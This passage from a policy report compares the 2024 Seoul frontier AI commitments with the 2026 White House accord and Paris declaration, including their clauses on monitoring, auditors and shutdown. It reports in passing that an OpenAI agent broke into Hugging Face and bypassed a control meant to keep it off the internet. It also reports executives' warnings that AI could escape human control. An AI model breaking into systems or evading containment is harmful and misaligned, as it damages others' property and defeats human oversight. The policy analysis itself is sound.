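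Smaller groups have moved faster. The G7 wrote its code in about seven months, and the EU has sent legally binding questions to companies whose models broke out of their tests. Signatories of the open letter to EU leaders also want Europe to back Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board. Virkkunen has raised cross-border incidents in the G7, the G20 and the UN at the same time, and the Security Council met separately on AI in September 2026. For now, a government that wants to hold a company to its Seoul promises will get further through the EU or California than through the UN.

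## What happened to the old commitments when the security framing returned in 2026

Some of the Seoul promises were written into law while the summits focused on other subjects. The rest were still voluntary in June 2026, when governments began to treat advanced AI as a danger again. The next six months showed how useful those neglected promises were to alarmed governments.

### Washington's measures in June

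The change began with worries about hacking. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order letting the government examine the most advanced models for national security risks up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily, and that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) links the order to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which had revealed alarming weaknesses in cybersecurity.

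Earlier drafts of the order had asked developers for 90 days of early access. The final order asks for 30, and some operators of critical infrastructure will also get access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government will also develop classified benchmarks for AI models, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

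On the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, including its reporting duty for developers. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls the June order a "full circle" after 17 months. But the government's review of new models came back in a weaker form, because Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and Trump's review is voluntary.

A national security memorandum followed on 6 June. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the order and the memorandum as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance", although faster AI adoption is also a stated aim of both.

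The government then barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on Friday 12 June the company took both offline to comply. According to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*, Anthropic did not believe that the potential security issue the government had raised justified this. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the government used the Commerce Department's export controls and that the models returned on 1 July. Its title describes the result as a de facto licensing system, though the June order disclaims one.

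The government's action in June comes closest of any event in 2026 to securitization in Wæver's sense, because the government invoked a danger to the nation and overrode ordinary trade. It did not need a voluntary commitment to do so. Under clause IV of the Seoul commitments, a company decides whether to withhold a model, using thresholds it has set in advance. Here the government made that decision, and it drew the line by nationality rather than by the safety of the model.

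### Evian and the Security Council

Five days after Anthropic's models went offline, the G7 leaders discussed AI over lunch in Evian with the heads of more than a dozen companies. President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognized that frontier models could be dangerous, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist". He asked the United States not to keep the most advanced AI to itself.

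Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, analyze risks impartially and help nations cooperate. Governments had created the AI summits, the network of institutes and the International AI Safety Report for much the same purposes. His request suggests he thought they were not serving those purposes well enough. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, told the Associated Press that the consensus at the lunch was "we need something".

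The alarm grew over the summer, mainly because an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Within days Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and resistance from Trump as obstacles. Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested that AI companies measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash.

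On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems. France did not sign, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted in its headline. Two days later the UN Security Council met on AI. According to *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, a Developpez.com report, leaders of three of the largest AI companies told the Council that AI systems might soon improve themselves, escape human control and threaten international security. Amodei said that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. Puel (2026), in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*, treats the episode as unprecedented at the Council.

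Securitization theory fits this meeting awkwardly. Wæver had in mind a state representative claiming special powers, whereas here company leaders were warning about their own products. They had chosen the audience with the most authority, since the Council can make security decisions that bind every UN member. Yet the declaration that governments and companies signed in Paris seven weeks later mentions the Council's meeting but no resolution, so the Council probably took up the subject without agreeing on what to do.

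### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump received company leaders at the White House and published a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because the administration calls AI in general "super intelligence". Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

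The accord contains four "layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes. Each company should:

- monitor what its models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment;
- give an internal team the power to make sure that these controls work;
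- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and oversee repairs.

The accord's wording is weaker than the newspaper's claim that it "mandates" these layers. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, says a government lawyer would strike both words from an agreement because nobody could ever show that a company had broken it. The word "will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

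No published account of the accord reports any reference to the Seoul commitments or other earlier promises. Martin compares the accord with the 2023 White House commitments, which he considers more detailed, but the comparison is his own. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, so they must have known about the older promises. A plausible reason for the omission is that Trump's government had scrapped Biden's AI order and had nothing to gain from crediting promises companies made under Biden.

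The accord at first contained no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met its AI task force, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

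These dates address part of Martin's criticism, because a journalist can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. Michael Kratsios, who had defended the turn away from safety in New Delhi, also attended the December meeting.

### The Paris declaration and its signatories

Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting produced a declaration called the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

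Early reports and official pages disagree about who signed the joint declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, the Canadian announcement listed six countries, ten companies and four non-governmental groups, with the list to be updated as others joined.

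The Dutch government published a later list on 10 November, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list, is missing without explanation.

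The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Amazon, Nvidia and xAI are also missing from the Dutch list, as are the G7 members Germany and Italy and the past AI summit hosts South Korea and India. Britain signed, although it had refused to sign the statement of the February 2025 Paris summit.

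The Paris Call's vocabulary is close to that of the Bletchley Declaration. It uses "risk" 13 times in about 880 words, or 14.8 times per 1,000 words, compared with 15.9 at Bletchley, 1.3 in the February 2025 statement and none at New Delhi. The signatories name the dangers that ministers had described at Seoul, including weapons and loss of control. But "safety" has not recovered. It appears four times, a slightly lower rate than in February 2025, and one of the four is in the name of the Seoul commitments. "Catastrophic" does not appear.

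The declaration is therefore more a return to a risk-based framing than to a security framing. Its signatories name no enemy and claim no emergency powers, although Macron spoke that day of "real risks to our collective security". The US government, by contrast, had used trade controls against a company and put an intelligence chief in charge of its task force.

The signatories credit five earlier efforts with having "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. The official French copy, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists one of them as the "Frontier Safety Commitments of the Seoul AI Summit". The others are the G7's Hiroshima process, the Evian meeting, the Security Council meeting and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the September appeal that France had not signed. The list omits the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations and the statement from France's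 own summit. Twenty-one months after French organizers left the companies' frameworks off their programme, the French president signed a text that credits the Seoul commitments.

### The clauses compared

The table sets the two new texts beside the Seoul commitments. The entries for the accord include the dates from December.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
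|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets and explains its own | None reported; minimum internal standards for controls | None; a common framework for evaluation, still to be written |
| Outside testing | Companies explain what part outsiders play | An outside auditor assesses whether controls work | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
| Shutdown | No development or deployment if risks cannot be kept below the threshold | None reported | Mechanisms for shutting models down, including in training and internal use |
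| Incident reporting | No numbered clause | Reports to a committee of the company's board | A commitment to share information and give early warning; details left open |
| Enforcement | None | None | None of its own; signatories commit to following national standards |
| Date for action | February 2025 | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Companies | 20 in the end | 6, all of them Seoul signatories | 9, of which 5 were Seoul signatories |

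Neither new text contains a threshold. However, the Paris signatories agreed to establish a common framework, which might one day include the shared thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul.

The shutdown clauses look similar, but the Seoul companies had said in clause IV when they would stop, while the Paris developers promised only to have the means of stopping, such as a way to pause or shut down a model's operations. Because the Paris developers did not say when they would use those means, a company could keep the promise without ever shutting anything down.

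The Paris clause is better than Seoul's in one respect, because it explicitly covers use inside the company, which the Seoul text leaves unclear.

The accord goes furthest on outside testing. At Seoul, companies agreed only to explain what part outsiders play, so a company with no outside evaluators could have complied by saying so. Under the accord, six companies have a date by which to hire one. But the auditor will assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", not whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a company could pass with a very dangerous model that it monitors well. In the Paris text, a single sentence qualifies the developers' promise to support independent evaluation with "where appropriate", "as appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices".

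Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris ones include information sharing and early warning about serious cyber incidents and loss of control over AI. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The details are tentative, since the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Companies covered by the California and EU laws already have to report serious incidents within days.

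The Paris signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognized. This repeats a legal duty for companies under the EU's AI Act and adds no obligation where a national government has set no standards.

### What an old promise supplies when alarm returns

Reactivation means that people start invoking a promise again after it has gone unused. The Paris declaration is the clearest example for the Seoul commitments, and it shows three things that an unused promise can provide.

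One use of the old commitments was as precedent. Macron wanted signatures from rival companies and from governments with different interests, and he could present his text as a continuation of those commitments. A company that had accepted clauses on severe risk in 2024 would find it awkward to object in 2026 that the subject was premature.

The Paris commitments are also worded similarly to Seoul's. The developers in Paris committed to a governance structure with "defined responsibilities, adequate resources", which closely resembles Seoul's clause VI on assigning people and sufficient resources. They also promised to disclose what models can and cannot do, a practice the Seoul companies had endorsed in their opening paragraphs. Similar phrases are common in corporate governance, and the Hiroshima code covers some of the same ground, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters copied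 from Seoul.

A third is a list of names, which lets outsiders ask particular companies why they are absent. Of the 20 Seoul signatories, five signed in Paris, six signed at the White House, and eleven signed neither new text. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three. The list was less useful for recruiting signatories, for which a recent invitation seems to have mattered more. At least seven of the nine companies that signed in Paris had attended the Evian lunch, including Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia, which had not signed at Seoul.

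Before November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had weakened their promises to pause. They could sign a declaration that praised the Seoul commitments without restoring them, since saying that the commitments "laid the groundwork" doesn't oblige anyone to keep them. The Paris signatories also had no official record of who had kept the commitments, because no summit had ever collected one.

The institutes' network fared better than the Seoul commitments. The Paris signatories mentioned them once, as history, but recognized a role for the network in making evaluation methods and results comparable between countries. The network had kept its members and had published testing guidance a few months earlier, so it could take on work immediately, as the NIH could after 2011 with its recombinant DNA guidelines.

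In Hansen's terms, Paris looks like a return to an old commitment after stabilisation, and the White House accord looks like a new negotiation after silencing. The same commitments had been neglected for the same years in both cases, but the governments reviving the subject had different records. France had only stopped talking about the Seoul promises, while the American government had openly rejected the approach behind them. The same promise may therefore be easy to revive in one country and useless in another.

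### Critics and defenders of the new texts

According to Stanciuc, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) complained that the Paris declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc adds that the declaration contains no shared risk limits. The comparison with Seoul supports the complaint, because the declaration also has no deadline, and its signatories can therefore be held to less than the Seoul companies could in February 2025.

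In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, strongly supported the first White House commitments and hoped they would lead to something binding (*Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*). Its newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the new accord as voluntary too. A second voluntary text is disappointing given that earlier hope. The same issue covers Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

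Martin objects that controls take staff and computing power that companies could use to make their models more capable. He argues that companies will move resources to safety only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as one spent on capabilities. In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, makes a similar case for legal liability and regulation. Trump opposes federal legislation and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

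On the other side, Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step. He sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves questions open. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start". The December dates give this view some support, since the companies came back with something more specific within ten weeks.

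Both sides may be right about different parts of the accord, as Responsible Care cut chemical accidents but not pollution. A model that breaks into someone else's computers is now expensive for its developer. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might face unpredictable legal claims. Controls against such break-ins will therefore probably last, but developers have no comparable commercial reason to test whether their models help with biological weapons.

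The accord may not be responsible even for the controls that last. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, and Wang and colleagues suspected the same of the 2023 commitments. Deutscher adds that existing guardrails do not always work, since OpenAI's model had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

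### Plans for Geneva

The next AI summit will be the first since the security framing returned. The Swiss government outlined its broad plans for the summit on 12 August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026), and a Swiss minister has called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process. Those plans predate the Security Council meeting, the White House accord and the Paris declaration, so the hosts made them before companies had anything new to report on.

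By the time delegates meet in June 2027, both White House deadlines will have passed. The Paris signatories did not name a meeting where they would account for their promises, and Britain wants to take the question of international standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 is a meeting of governments, while company leaders usually attend the AI summits. If the Swiss hosts gave companies a session to report on their frameworks, auditors and shutdown mechanisms, they would restore the occasion for reporting that the Seoul commitments lost in February 2025.
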